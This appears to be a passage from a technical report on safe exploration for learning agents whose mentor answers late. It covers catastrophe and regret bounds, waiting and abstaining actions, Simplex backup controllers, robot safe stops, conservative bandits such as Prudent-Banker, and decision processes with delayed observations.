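The table above avoids this problem only because the mentor answers safety queries before the agent acts. Suppose that the delay is 10, the safety answers are late as well, and the agent acts on its proposals in the meantime. It still makes at most 20 wrong proposals on average, but the distance test no longer limits the harm they do. The bound on total added risk then rises from 0.2 to 20, which is no bound at all. (This is an original calculation.)

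## What the agent can safely do while it waits

The bound on added risk fails if safety answers come late, but this leaves open whether a better algorithm could keep the agent safe. An original calculation in the model of Plaut and colleagues shows that, with a delay of even one round, no algorithm can make the chance of catastrophe vanish unless the agent knows a safe action in advance.

### One late answer

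In each round, the state x is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The mentor always takes the same action, which is safe, but the agent does not know which one it is. If the agent takes the other action, it survives the round with probability 1 − (½ − |x − ½|). This probability is 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, falls to ½ at x = ½, and averages ¾ over x.

The problem meets every condition of the guarantee. The mentor has only two possible policies, so the policy class has VC and Littlestone dimension 1. The states are fully random, and local generalization holds because the mentor gives the same answer in every state. If the mentor answers immediately, one query reveals the safe action, and the agent never takes a risk.

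For a safety query, Δ = 0 means that the answer comes before the action, so with a delay of Δ the agent acts Δ times on a guess. If it sticks to one guess, it survives with probability

½ + ½(¾)^Δ.

The formula gives 87.5% for a delay of one round and about 62% for a delay of five. It does not depend on the horizon T, so a longer run does not bring the agent any closer to matching the mentor, who always survives.

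Trying both actions does not improve the agent's chance of survival. Let a be the chance of surviving the rounds spent on the first action if that action is the wrong one, and let b be the same for the second. The agent then survives with probability (a + b)/2. If it stuck to one guess in the same states, it would survive with probability (1 + ab)/2. This is higher by (1 − a)(1 − b)/2, which is never negative.

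Work on learning under unknown constraints usually avoids this difficulty by assumption. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025), for example, assumes that the learner has a safe starting point, because otherwise "even the first point might not be safe".

### The price of a waiting action

Now suppose that the agent has a waiting action, which it can repeat safely and which leaves the state unchanged. In an unfamiliar state it asks, waits until the answer comes, and then takes the mentor's action in the same state it asked about. It never acts on a guess, so the catastrophe bound holds again, provided the training answers also arrive in time. The agent pays for this in lost reward. (The calculations in this subsection are original.)

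Suppose the clock stopped whenever the agent waited, so that it still had T active rounds. Its regret would then be the same as with a prompt mentor. Because the clock actually keeps running, the agent loses one active round at the end of the run for each round it waits. Each lost round adds at most 1 to the regret, and each safety query causes at most Δ rounds of waiting, so the total increase is at most Δ times the number of safety queries.

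With the journal paper's settings, Plaut and colleagues bound the number of safety queries at order T^(n/(n+1)), which is 10,000 for a million rounds (T) and two-dimensional states (n = 2). If each answer is delayed by 10 rounds, the agent waits for 100,000 rounds, or 10% of the run, which roughly doubles the earlier bound on reward regret. These figures omit constants. With them included, the earlier limit of 60,000 safety queries would allow 600,000 rounds of waiting.

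The loss stays sublinear if Δ grows more slowly than T^(1/(n+1)), which is 100 in this example. The same threshold applied to late training answers, but the agent should not wait for those, because waiting 10 rounds for each of 100,000 training queries would take up the whole run.

Waiting adds much less regret in Kosoy's setting. The regret, in units of one round's reward, is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the agent delegates about (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times. Waiting Δ rounds for each delegation therefore adds negligible regret if Δ is well below the ratio of the two, (1 − γ)^(−1/2). For γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, that ratio is 10,000 rounds, and a delay of 10 rounds adds about 1,000 rounds of waiting to a regret of about a million. Kosoy bounds only the chance of exceeding a given number of delegations, but allowing for that multiplies the waiting by at most a logarithmic factor and adds at most a term of the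 same order as the regret.

A waiting action has to be extremely safe because the agent uses it so often. Over 100,000 waiting rounds, a risk of one in a million per round adds up to about 0.1, as much as the whole catastrophe bound in the example. The action also has to stay safe for as long as the answer might take. If delays average 10 rounds and follow an exponential distribution, the agent must be able to wait safely for about 115 rounds per query to keep the chance that any answer comes too late below 0.1 over 10,000 queries.

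### Declining to act

Some agents can wait by doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut study one that has no mentor but can always abstain. The agent starts with a baseline policy that works well in familiar situations, and in each round it either commits to that policy or abstains. Abstaining earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing earns a positive reward at the origin, and that reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

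Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If an input falls outside these cubes, the agent abstains.
3. In each cube, it keeps the average reward from its past commitments. If that average is so low that neither noise nor variation within the cube could explain it, the agent abstains there from then on.
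4. Otherwise it commits and updates the average.

The ball limits the loss from any one commitment to roughly L ln T, which a long run can make up for. Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution like this is necessary. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution is not enough if every input is at distance T. No algorithm can then guarantee sublinear regret, because the loss from a single test could be as large as the value of the entire run.

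The regret of their algorithm is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2))(ln T)^(n+1), plus T times the probability that an input falls outside the ball. For two-dimensional inputs, the first term is larger than T itself until the run reaches about 10²⁰ rounds. (This is an original calculation without constants.)

An agent with a late mentor could abstain in unfamiliar states and keep working in familiar ones. The agent learns nothing about committing when it abstains, so a late answer would fill a gap in Liaw and Plaut's model. But the agent would still learn by making mistakes in familiar states. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a given run length T, because a long enough run would make up for any of them, which is not true of a trap.

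The model also assumes that abstaining is always safe. Liaw and Plaut list surgical assistance among the safety-critical uses of learning systems, but a surgical robot that stops while closing an artery may do as much harm as one that makes a wrong move.

### Backup controllers

When engineers cannot rely on stopping a system to keep it safe, they use backup controllers. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler one that engineers can trust. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

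Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program runs alongside a slow, verified one. A checker tests the fast program's output, and a timer limits how long it may take. If the output is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program. The result is correct whatever replaces the fast program, "including the use of a human to do the sorting". A mentor who responds late could therefore replace it too.

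It is often impossible to check whether a command to a physical machine is correct, so the system instead checks that the command keeps the machine in a state the backup controller can handle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting there, can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a policy as safe in a state only if the fallback controller can handle every state the policy's actions could lead to. An agent that starts in a recoverable state and passes this test in every round can always switch to the backup when it needs to wait.

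The backup can keep the machine running instead of stopping it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses control laws developed for the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilize, so that the aircraft keeps flying if the main controller fails. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll and pull-up manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

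*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that even the backup need not be verified in advance if the system checks the backup's commands during operation. In one case study, neural networks provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

An electricity network can't pause either. The learning agent in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) hands control to a conventional optimizer when it is too uncertain about its own action. The optimizer plans one period at a time under the same network constraints. The designers set the uncertainty threshold so that the agent would have handed over in all but a chosen fraction of the test states where it performed badly. This method resembles the familiarity test of Plaut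 and colleagues, except that the optimizer answers immediately.

A fallback that does useful work also reduces the reward lost while waiting. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), the fallback controller is guaranteed to reach the goal, perhaps inefficiently, and a learned policy takes over where it can do better. If such a fallback earned 80% of the maximum reward, the 100,000 waiting rounds in the example above would add 20,000 to the regret instead of 100,000 (an original calculation). But the machine moves while the fallback runs, so the mentor's answer may be out of date when it arrives.

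Designers still have to decide when to switch. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing time and caution. Conditions worked out in advance are quick to check, but they can make the system switch when it doesn't need to. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) points out that existing methods for designing backups set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. This matters for a waiting agent because a backup that would work now may fail if the agent first waits a few rounds for its mentor.

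### When stopping causes the accident

A humanoid robot in mid-stride may fall if it tries to stop. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) trains a stopping policy together with two estimators that predict whether the policy will work. If either estimator gives a bad reading at any of the last five steps, the robot damps its joints and falls in a more controlled way instead of trying to stop upright.

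In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 trials that started from recorded human movements unlike its training data. That is a high rate for one emergency stop but a poor one for a waiting action. If each stop succeeded independently with that probability, the chance of getting through 20 of them would be 48%. (This is an original calculation.)

In a separate test, the estimators approved only 31 of 797 stops that would have failed, but they also rejected about 10% of the stops that would have succeeded. The robot could rarely stop from some states. In the hardest of five movements that Long and colleagues tried on a physical robot, it failed to stop in 28 of 30 attempts. They note that a robot that can't stop immediately might be able to stop after continuing its movement briefly, but their system doesn't consider this option.

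A robot may therefore need several fallbacks. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists four, in the order the robot tries them: braking, reversing to the last state that had a safe action, planning again with more candidates, and asking a human to take control. The first three don't require an answer from a human. The paper also calls for reporting how often the robot uses each fallback, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is useless.

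An agent that learns when to fall back on a safe option can end up taking it always or almost never, depending on the reward. In a maze experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), an agent could reach a goal or settle for a safe square with a smaller reward. Standard training methods soon produced a policy that always went to the safe square when it was worth 0.3 or more, and one of these methods produced a policy that almost never went there when it was worth 0.1. The paper's own method learned to use the safe square when the agent was uncertain, and it was much less sensitive to the size of the reward.

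### Policies already known to be safe

Some learning algorithms with regret bounds start with a complete policy that is known to be safe. In a constrained decision process, the agent must keep an expected cost, such as fuel use, below a limit in every episode. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) assumes that the agent knows one policy that meets the limit by a margin d.

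The agent uses this policy to keep its experiments within the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy has a cost of at most 8, and a new policy might have a cost of up to 14. At the start of the episode, the agent chooses the safe policy with probability (14 − 10)/(14 − 8), or two thirds, and the new one otherwise. The expected cost is then at most 10. As the agent learns more about the new policy, its upper estimate of that policy's cost falls, and it can use the policy more often.

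A small margin d makes this slow, because the agent has to use the safe policy most of the time. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm therefore looks first for a policy with a larger margin. If ρ is the largest margin that any policy achieves, the regret over T episodes is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), and they prove that no safe algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. With a million episodes, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 2,200. Relying on the original policy throughout would give a bound of 100,000. (These figures are original calculations without constants.)

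*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh et al., 2025) reduces the use of the safe policy further. The agent runs the safe policy only while its estimate of that policy's margin is uncertain, and the number of such episodes grows logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

These methods are better suited to limiting fuel use than to limiting the risk of catastrophe. To keep the total risk over a million episodes below 0.1, the limit would have to be 10⁻⁷ per episode. Neither margin can exceed the limit, so 1/(dρ) would be at least 10¹⁴, and the bound would be meaningless. (This calculation is also original to this report.) While its mentor is away, the agent can still run the safe policy without experimenting. It doesn't need to be able to stop, but the policy's own risk must be low enough to accept for the mentor's whole absence.

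### Keeping a way back

An agent can also stay where it can still return to a safe place. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) compares this to a novice who flies a model helicopter low enough to land safely if the engine were cut, and to a skier who avoids valleys that have no lift.

A policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time could get home with probability at least δ. For an agent with a mentor, an answer's failure to arrive could serve as the recall.

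The agent must be able to follow the path back with what it knows. Suppose the path back from some place is either up or to the left, with equal probability, and the wrong choice is fatal. A safe return exists in both cases, but the agent does not know which one it faces. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works with probability δ across all environments the agent considers possible. They also define safety for whole policies rather than for states, because a risk that is acceptable once may not be acceptable after many visits.

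Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. The agent first makes a cautious estimate of its chance of getting home from each state. It then picks the policy that explores the most while keeping the expected value of that estimate above δ at the time of recall.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) shows the effect of leaving this requirement out in a simulation of a rover exploring the ground around a crater. A version of the method that checked whether each step was safe, but not whether the rover could return safely, soon left the rover with no safe path to its next target. The full method explored more than 80% of the area the rover could safely reach.

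The guarantee covers a single recall, but late answers can force the agent to return home many times. With δ = 0.99 and independent outcomes, the chance of getting home 100 times in a row is 37%. To keep the total risk to 0.1 over 10,000 safety queries, δ would have to be about 0.99999. (These are original calculations.) The home state also has to be safe to stay in. A helicopter hovering over its base is still using fuel, so it has to land if the wait is long.

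### Asking ahead

If the mentor takes Δ rounds to answer, the agent can ask Δ rounds before it needs to know. The protocol of Plaut and colleagues does not allow this, because the agent may ask only about its current state. The mentor would have to judge situations that the agent describes but has not reached, and the agent would have to know which states it might reach. (The calculations in this subsection are original.)

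The number of questions depends on how uncertain the agent's future is. If it has two actions with two possible outcomes each, it could reach up to 4^Δ different states in Δ rounds, or about 1,000 for a delay of 5 and a million for a delay of 10. If it commits to its actions in advance, only the outcomes can vary, and the numbers fall to 32 and about 1,000. If it also knows the outcomes, it needs to ask only one question.

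When the states form a continuum, the agent can't ask about every state it might reach, so it has to use the answer for a nearby one. Local generalization limits the added risk to L times the distance between the two states. Suppose that L is 1 and the agent relies on nearby answers in 10,000 rounds, the number of safety queries in the earlier example. For the total added risk to stay below 0.1, each answer must come from a state within 0.00001 of the one where the agent uses it. If a two-dimensional state can change by 0.001 per round, covering everything within reach in 10 rounds takes about a million questions. In n dimensions the number grows as Δⁿ, so waiting, where it is safe, requires far fewer questions.

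The agent avoids this growth if it can choose when to enter unfamiliar territory. It then asks only about the state it wants to enter next, and carries on with familiar work until the answer comes. A car can similarly ask about a doubtful stretch of road before reaching it. If answers take three seconds and the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second should ask at least 40 metres ahead. It covers 30 metres while it waits and needs the other 10 to stop if no answer has come. At 30 metres per second, the distance rises to 180 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the car can't see that far, it has to slow down before it asks.

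## Leaving a trusted baseline on delayed evidence

An agent can run a safe fallback policy for as long as its mentor is away, but to do better than that policy, it has to try other actions and judge them by their results. If the results come late, the agent can continue a harmful experiment for many rounds before it finds out. Bandit researchers call the trusted policy the baseline and look for ways to improve on it while losing almost nothing relative to it.

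### Exploring within a budget

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new versions of its website without ever letting revenue fall more than 10% below its current level. In their model, one action is the default, and after every round the agent's total reward must be at least 90% of what the default would have earned. The agent can risk only the reward above that minimum on exploring.

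Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round. Each round of it adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried action might earn nothing, which would take out 0.45, so the agent has to play the default nine times before it can afford one trial. (This is an original calculation.)

The Conservative UCB algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each action's average reward. In each round, it picks the action with the highest upper limit. It then calculates the budget pessimistically, counting the new action and all past ones at their lower limits. If the budget would stay above zero, it takes the action. Otherwise, it plays the default.

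A simpler method saves up the whole budget first and then explores freely. With ten alternatives and a million rounds, an ordinary bandit algorithm has regret of about 3,200. The simpler method multiplies this by 20, whereas Conservative UCB adds only about 200. If an adversary chooses the alternatives' rewards, the proven addition is about 4,000. (These figures are original calculations from the paper's formulas, without constants and logarithms.)

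Late results slow Conservative UCB down but do not make it unsafe, as long as the delays don't depend on the rewards. An action whose results are pending keeps a wide confidence interval, so the budget counts its reward as close to the lowest possible value. (This is an original observation.) The baseline's reward may also be uncertain. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows that an agent that allows separately for errors in the baseline and the alternative can count a shared error twice, and so fall back on the baseline more often than necessary.

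The weakness of a percentage limit is that the total loss it permits grows with the length of the run. If the default averages a reward of 0.5 per round, a 10% limit permits a loss of 50,000 over a million rounds.

### Why the baseline has to experiment

A stricter goal is to lose at most a constant amount to the baseline, however long the run. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) proves that this rules out learning if the baseline is a single action and the agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. With two actions and T rounds, an agent whose worst-case regret against the baseline is B has worst-case regret of order T/B against the other action. Over a million rounds, lowering B from 100 to 10 raises the regret against the other action from about 10,000 to about 100,000. To lose so little to the baseline, the agent has to take it almost every time, so it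 can't find out whether the other action is better.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a baseline that chooses at random and gives every action a probability of at least δ, so the agent learns about every action just by following the baseline. In rock-paper-scissors, their example, choosing at random never loses on average but never exploits a weak opponent. Their algorithm can exploit a weak opponent while risking an expected loss of at most 1 over the whole game. Its regret against the best action is of order √T/δ, and they prove that regret of at least √(T/δ) is unavoidable.

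### How Prudent-Banker shifts its trust

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Prudent-Banker*, extend this method to late results. Their algorithm mixes the baseline with a learner designed for delayed feedback. Let R be a bound on the learner's regret, calculated from the length of the run and a guess at the total delay D. The learner's share of the decisions, λ, starts at 1/R. Each round then goes as follows:

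1. The learner proposes probabilities for the actions, using the results that have arrived.
2. The agent follows the learner with probability λ and the baseline otherwise.
3. When a result arrives, the agent divides the loss by the probability with which it took that action, and passes this estimate to the learner.
4. The agent adds up the estimates that have arrived since the last restart. If the baseline's total exceeds that of the best single action by more than 2R plus a slack ξ, the agent doubles λ and resets the learner. This is a soft restart.
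5. If the total delay exceeds the guess, the agent raises the guess, resets the learner and returns λ to its new, lower starting value. This is a hard restart.

Huang, Dai and Huang's 2023 learner limits each result's influence on later decisions. When too few results have arrived, it compensates by choosing more evenly among the actions.

The doubling keeps the agent's losses small because an earlier gain covers the extra loss that each increase in trust could cause. Suppose R is 1,000 and no results are pending. In the first phase, the learner can lose at most 1,000 to the baseline, and the agent follows the learner once in 1,000 rounds, so the agent loses at most 1 on average. A soft restart happens only when the baseline is more than 2,000 behind the best action. The learner is at most 1,000 behind that action, so the learner is at least 1,000 ahead of the baseline, and the agent has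 gained at least 1.

Doubling λ then puts at most 2 at risk, and the agent has already gained 1. By the next restart it has gained 3 in total, and it risks 4. It therefore never expects to end up more than 1 behind. After ten restarts, the learner makes every decision.

### Losses the test cannot see

When results arrive late, the test in step 4 can mislead the agent. The action that looks best may have done badly in rounds whose results are still pending, so the agent's apparent lead over the baseline may not be real. If so, the agent would double λ without having made the gain needed to offset the increase.

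The slack ξ allows for this. If m results are pending, the oldest has waited at least m rounds, the next at least m − 1, and so on, so their delays total at least m(m + 1)/2. A total delay of D therefore allows at most about √(2D) pending results, or 100 when D = 5,050. Until the learner takes over completely, the agent takes each action with a probability of at least about δ/2, so step 3 can turn a loss of 1 into an estimate of 2/δ. Hu and colleagues set the slack at the largest possible total of the pending estimates, 2m/δ, which is of order √D/δ. With 100 pending results and δ = 0.01, the slack is 20,000.

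This is probably more than the agent needs. It decides when to restart from the results it has received, and these carry no information about which action it happened to draw in a pending round. If the delays are fixed in advance, each pending result therefore counts for at most 1 on average, and a slack of about √(2D) should be enough. (This is an original argument.)

Hard restarts have a useful side effect when results stop arriving altogether. If the guess at the total delay is 1,000, an outage of about 45 rounds exceeds it, because the waiting times add up to roughly 1 + 2 + … + 45. The agent then goes back to following its baseline almost all the time, even if the learner had taken over completely. For this to work, the agent has to count how long each pending result has waited so far, since it can't yet know the final delay. (These are original observations.)

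### The guarantees and the lower bound

Each hard restart begins a new stage, in which the agent's expected loss to the baseline is again at most 1. The guess at least doubles each time, so there are at most about log₂ D + 1 stages, and regret against the baseline has the same bound. For a million rounds with an average delay of 100, D is 100 million and the bound is about 28.

Against the best action, the stated bound is of order √(T/δ) + √(D/δ), apart from logarithms. With δ = 0.01, that is about 110,000 in the same example. Without delay, it matches the lower bound of Müller and colleagues. The detailed proof, however, also contains a term of order √D/δ that comes from the slack and is missing from the stated bound. In the example this term is a million, as much as the agent could lose in the whole run. The smaller slack suggested above would remove it. (The figures and the comparison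 are original.)

Hu and colleagues also state a matching lower bound. For some delay sequences, any algorithm whose regret against the baseline is at most log D must have regret of order √(T/δ) + √(D/δ) against the best action. The proof uses two environments that differ only in whether one action is slightly better or slightly worse than the others. An agent that often takes this action loses too much to the baseline when the action is worse, and an agent that rarely takes it misses the gains when the action is better. The agent can't tell the environments apart quickly, because it sees no results from a block of rounds until the block is over.

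This proof does not show that longer delays make safe learning harder. With a fixed delay of q rounds, D is about qT, so the proof's bound of order √(D/(qδ)) is about √(T/δ), which is already unavoidable without delay. The same is true of every delay sequence the theorem covers. (This is an original observation from the formulas.) The true delay term therefore lies between √(D ln N), which bandits with N actions face even without a baseline to protect, and the stated guarantee's √(D/δ).

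### A test with a baseline chosen in hindsight

Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation with 100 actions and 50,000 rounds. Each action's average loss changed at random about every 100 rounds. They compared no delay with geometric delays, which are mostly short, and heavy-tailed delays, which are occasionally long. A further test used delays of one round. In the delayed conditions, only 3% of results were late, and the total delay was between 1,545 and 3,927 rounds, an average of less than 0.08 rounds per result. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the algorithm would perform with a mentor who is usually late.

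Without delay, the learner's share rose to 1 and stayed there. With delays, it repeatedly rose and fell back as hard restarts occurred. The agent's total loss stayed close to the baseline's, and with geometric delays it was lower for a long stretch.

The other two methods used a budget like that of Wu and colleagues. Safe-EXP3-IX, which combined the budget with a learner for adversarial problems, explored widely and lost much more than Prudent-Banker. Conservative UCB came closest to the best action, but its default was the best action in hindsight, and it knew that action's average reward.

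Prudent-Banker had a similar advantage. Its baseline took the best action in hindsight with probability 90.1% and each of the others with probability 0.1%. Nobody could build such a baseline in advance. It also left the agent little to gain, since by this report's own estimate the best action would have beaten it by only about 140 over the whole run. The experiment shows how the agent behaves when its baseline is excellent, but not whether it can safely leave a mediocre one.

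The run also cannot have used the threshold from the proof. With these settings, the formula requires the baseline to fall more than 91,000 behind, but its estimated loss over 50,000 rounds can't be much above 50,000 while the learner's share is still tiny. The test would never have triggered a soft restart, so the experiment must have used a lower threshold, which the theorem does not cover. (This too is an original calculation.)

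### What it would take to exclude a fatal action

The guarantee limits accumulated loss, and it requires a baseline that tries every action. If one of the 100 actions were fatal and the baseline took it with probability 0.001 each round, the probability of surviving 50,000 rounds would be about 2 × 10⁻²². The theorem would not apply to a baseline worth trusting, because such a baseline would never take the fatal action.

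The model also has no way to represent a fatal action. No loss exceeds 1, and the next round starts as if nothing had happened. If each unit of loss stood for a catastrophe, the bound of 28 in the earlier example would allow 28 more catastrophes than the baseline on average. Starting λ at c/R instead of 1/R would reduce this to 28c, with only a logarithmic increase in regret against the best action. But the agent would still have to learn from its losses, and a fatal action looks no different from a harmless one until the agent takes it. (The calculations in this subsection are original.)

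One remedy is to let the learner use only actions that the baseline already takes. Müller and colleagues point out that their guarantee against the baseline still holds under this restriction, although the agent then competes only with the best of those actions. Kosoy's agent similarly treats an action as safe because a sane advisor might take it. The restriction prevents the agent from discovering new actions. It also fails if an action is safe only in moderation. A baseline might skip a brake inspection one day in a hundred, and a learner that observed no harm from this might skip it every day. To rule that out, the theory would need states that record brake wear and a baseline whose permitted actions depend on the state.

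*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) applies the limit to each round instead of to the running total, so the agent can't use earlier good rounds to offset one disastrous action. But if the reward is the chance of surviving the round, the limit has the same problem as Zuo and Stradi's cost limit, because it has to be about 10⁻⁷ for a million rounds. Wu and colleagues note that even for a running total, a limit this tight leaves only a constant budget for exploring. Their bound on the extra regret would then exceed the length of the run.

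The agent still needs outside evidence, such as a mentor's answer, before it can safely go beyond what its baseline does. A larger slack cannot replace that evidence, because it only makes the agent wait for more results of actions it has already taken.

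## Acting on out-of-date observations and advice

A mentor's answer helps only if it still fits the agent's situation when it arrives, and the agent's view of that situation may also be out of date. In the delayed-feedback problems of Kulkarni and colleagues, losses arrive late but the agent always sees its current state. But a robot whose camera images arrive half a second late must act without knowing exactly where it is. With an observation delay of Δ, the agent sees the state of round t − Δ in round t.

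### The delayed decision process

The last state the agent saw is not enough to predict what happens next, because the agent has acted Δ times since then. But the agent remembers those actions. It can combine them with the last observed state to form an augmented state:

(state in round t − Δ, action in round t − Δ, …, action in round t − 1).

Adding the list of actions taken since the last observed state to that state makes the problem a Markov decision process again. The next observation depends only on the old state and the oldest action on the list, which the agent then drops as it adds its newest one. The augmented state also determines the probability of every state the agent might be in now, and older history adds no information. The reward has to arrive as late as the state, since an earlier reward would reveal something about the current state.

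*Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) proves that a process with constant or random delays can be reduced to one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. It also shows that, for the agent, seeing the state late is equivalent to having its actions take effect late.

With |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of Δ rounds, there are |S| × |A|^Δ augmented states. With 100 states and four actions, a delay of five rounds gives 102,400, and a delay of ten gives about 105 million.

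### Waiting, ignoring the delay, or predicting

In *Learning and planning in environments with delayed feedback* (2009), Walsh, Nouri and colleagues look for ways to avoid this growth. The simplest is to wait after each action until its result is visible, which requires a waiting action. With a delay of five rounds, the agent then acts in one round out of six. Alternatively, the agent can ignore the delay and treat the old state as current, which works if little changes in Δ rounds.

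The paper's own method, Model Based Simulation, predicts the current state. The agent learns a model of the environment, starts from the last state it saw, and runs its recent actions through the model, taking the most likely outcome at each step. It then takes the action that would be best in the predicted state if there were no delay. It therefore plans for only 100 states rather than 102,400.

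The prediction is exact if every action has only one possible outcome, but otherwise errors build up. If the most likely outcome occurs 99% of the time, all five predictions are right with probability 95%, and if it occurs 90% of the time, the probability falls to 59% (original calculations). An agent that plans only for the most likely state also ignores the risk that an action would be fatal in another possible state. Walsh and colleagues proved in the conference version, *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback*, that the general planning problem is NP-hard, so no shortcut is likely to work for every environment.

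Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, compared several methods on simulated control tasks. In one task, a cart has to keep a pole upright for up to 1,000 steps. Without delay, the standard algorithm kept it upright for an average of 964 steps over the course of training.

| Delay | Ignoring the delay | Predicting the state | Augmented state | Lee and colleagues |
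|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 926 | 936 | 950 |
| 10 | 21 | 714 | 932 | 937 |
| 20 | 24 | 68 | 341 | 637 |

Ignoring the delay failed badly even when the delay was short. At a delay of 20, prediction failed almost as badly, and the augmented state had become too large to learn from efficiently.

Lee and colleagues merge augmented states that imply the same probabilities for the current state. On an open grid, for example, a robot ends up in the same square whether it moves left and then up or up and then left. If outcomes are certain, at most |S| merged states remain, so the 102,400 augmented states shrink back to 100, and the best policy is still optimal. If outcomes are random, the method merges states with nearly the same probabilities, and Lee and colleagues bound the resulting loss.

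The version tested on control tasks is justified only when outcomes are certain. At a delay of ten, adding random errors of 10% of the maximum action reduced scores to between 65% and 84% of their noise-free level. The theory also assumes a fixed delay.

Random delays can scramble the order in which states arrive. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) lets the agent use a state only after it has used all earlier ones. Its conservative agent turns a random delay with a known maximum into a constant one, so that methods for fixed delays apply. The drawback is that rare long delays then determine how old every observation is. If most states arrive after two rounds but a few take 20, the agent always acts on information that is 20 rounds old. (This last point is an original observation.)

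### Learning with late observations

The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay, but regret need not. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, consider K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. For a delay of at most Δ, shorter than an episode, their algorithm's regret is of order

(Δ + 1)^(5/2) √(H³SAK),

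apart from logarithms and a term that does not grow with √K. Without delay, this is the standard rate. The algorithm plans with augmented states but does not learn about each one separately. Every change from one augmented state to the next involves a single step of the original environment, so the agent has to learn the outcomes of only 400 combinations of state and action, not 409,600.

For short delays, the bound of Chen and colleagues is no better than treating all the augmented states as unrelated. With four actions and a delay of five, their factor of (Δ + 1)^(5/2) is about 88, whereas treating the states as unrelated would multiply regret by √1,024, or 32. Their bound becomes the smaller one at a delay of eight. (These figures are this report's own calculation and omit constants.) Chen and colleagues also prove that some increase in regret is unavoidable, but their lower bound grows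 only as √Δ, so the true penalty may be much smaller than their upper bound.

This regret compares the agent with the best policy that has the same delay. That policy may itself be poor, and one extra round can make the difference. Chen and colleagues construct an environment with two possible states, one of which is chosen at random at the start of each episode. The state then stays the same until step d + 1, the only step that earns a reward, and the right action in that step depends on it. With a delay of d, the agent sees the starting state just in time and always chooses correctly. With a delay of d + 1, it has to guess, and it loses half the reward on average. If the wrong action were fatal, the extra round would raise the best achievable policy's chance of catastrophe from zero to one half, and the agent's regret against that policy could still be zero. (The fatal version is an original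 variation.)

### Observations that never arrive

Chen and colleagues also study observations that never arrive. Each observation reaches the agent with probability at least λ, independently of the others, and the agent knows when one is missing. To learn what an action does, the agent has to see the states both before and after it, which happens in about λ² of steps. If only 10% of observations arrive, the agent sees both states in about 1% of steps, and the regret bound is about 100 times larger than with nearly complete observations.

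A second algorithm has a better rate in the number of states, provided that fewer than one observation in A goes missing. With four actions, more than three quarters of observations must arrive. The proof relies on long gaps being rare. At a loss rate of 10%, for example, five particular observations in a row are all lost with probability 0.00001. A broken connection, however, loses every observation until someone repairs it, and a model of independent losses treats such an outage as practically impossible. (The example and the comparison are original.)

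*Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) bounds worst-case regret for an agent that never observes the state. The agent must know limits on the gaps between its decisions and on how much the starting state can affect total reward. The paper likens the second limit to a diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another. An environment with a trap has an infinite diameter, so this kind of result does not help where mistakes cannot be undone.

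### Shields that see only old states

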